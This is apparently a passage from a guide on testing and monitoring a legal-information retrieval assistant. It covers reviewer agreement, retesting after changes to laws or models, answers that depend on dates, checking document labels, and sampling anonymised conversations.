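A service should have two people separately mark at least part of the sample, because even qualified reviewers disagree. The two lawyers in the study by Curran and colleagues had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.66. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, experts needed over an hour per question to check the documents the systems had found, but a question about leave should take much less time if the official page is attached. A program can do the simplest checks, such as whether the source's country matches the user's, and people can do the rest.

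### Monitoring after launch

A test result can go out of date as soon as a law, document, model or translator changes. The service should rerun its fixed test after every such change, and add new cases regularly so that builders do not tune the assistant to the old ones.

Replacing the documents may not update the answers. Zhang and Choi replaced a search-based model's 2018 version of Wikipedia with one from 2021. On questions whose answers had changed in between, its accuracy rose only from 7.2 to 11.5 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent on questions whose answers had stayed the same. Current models follow their documents much better, but *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* still lists using real legal sources from the wrong period as a typical fault of legal RAG.

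When a law changes, the service should test questions about situations before and after the date of the change. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) points out that the right answer can depend on whether a provision was in force on a particular day. For example, Sri Lanka used to limit maternity leave based on a woman's number of births, and a woman in a dispute over leave she took before that limit was dropped may need the old rule. It is better to keep the old text, with its dates, because deleting it would leave her question without a source.

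The labels need regular checks too. In *MuninAI*, a program looks for faulty records every 15 minutes and moves them out of the searchable collection until a person reviews them. One audit flagged wrong titles on 22.4 per cent of the records that members had uploaded. Between 30 and 40 per cent of those flags were mistaken, so roughly one in seven of these records had a wrong title. These were scientific papers, and a small government corpus should be easier to keep clean. But if a similar program removed the only Sri Lankan page on maternity leave, it would create the same gap as the missing-document test. The service should therefore run that test whenever a country loses a document.

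Each month, reviewers could read a random sample of real conversations from every country the service covers, with extra conversations from countries with few users. The service should remove names and other identifying details first. Complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. If the service records the document numbers used for each answer, it can count how many answers relied on a page later found to have the wrong country label. It could then publish a correction in the languages of those answers.
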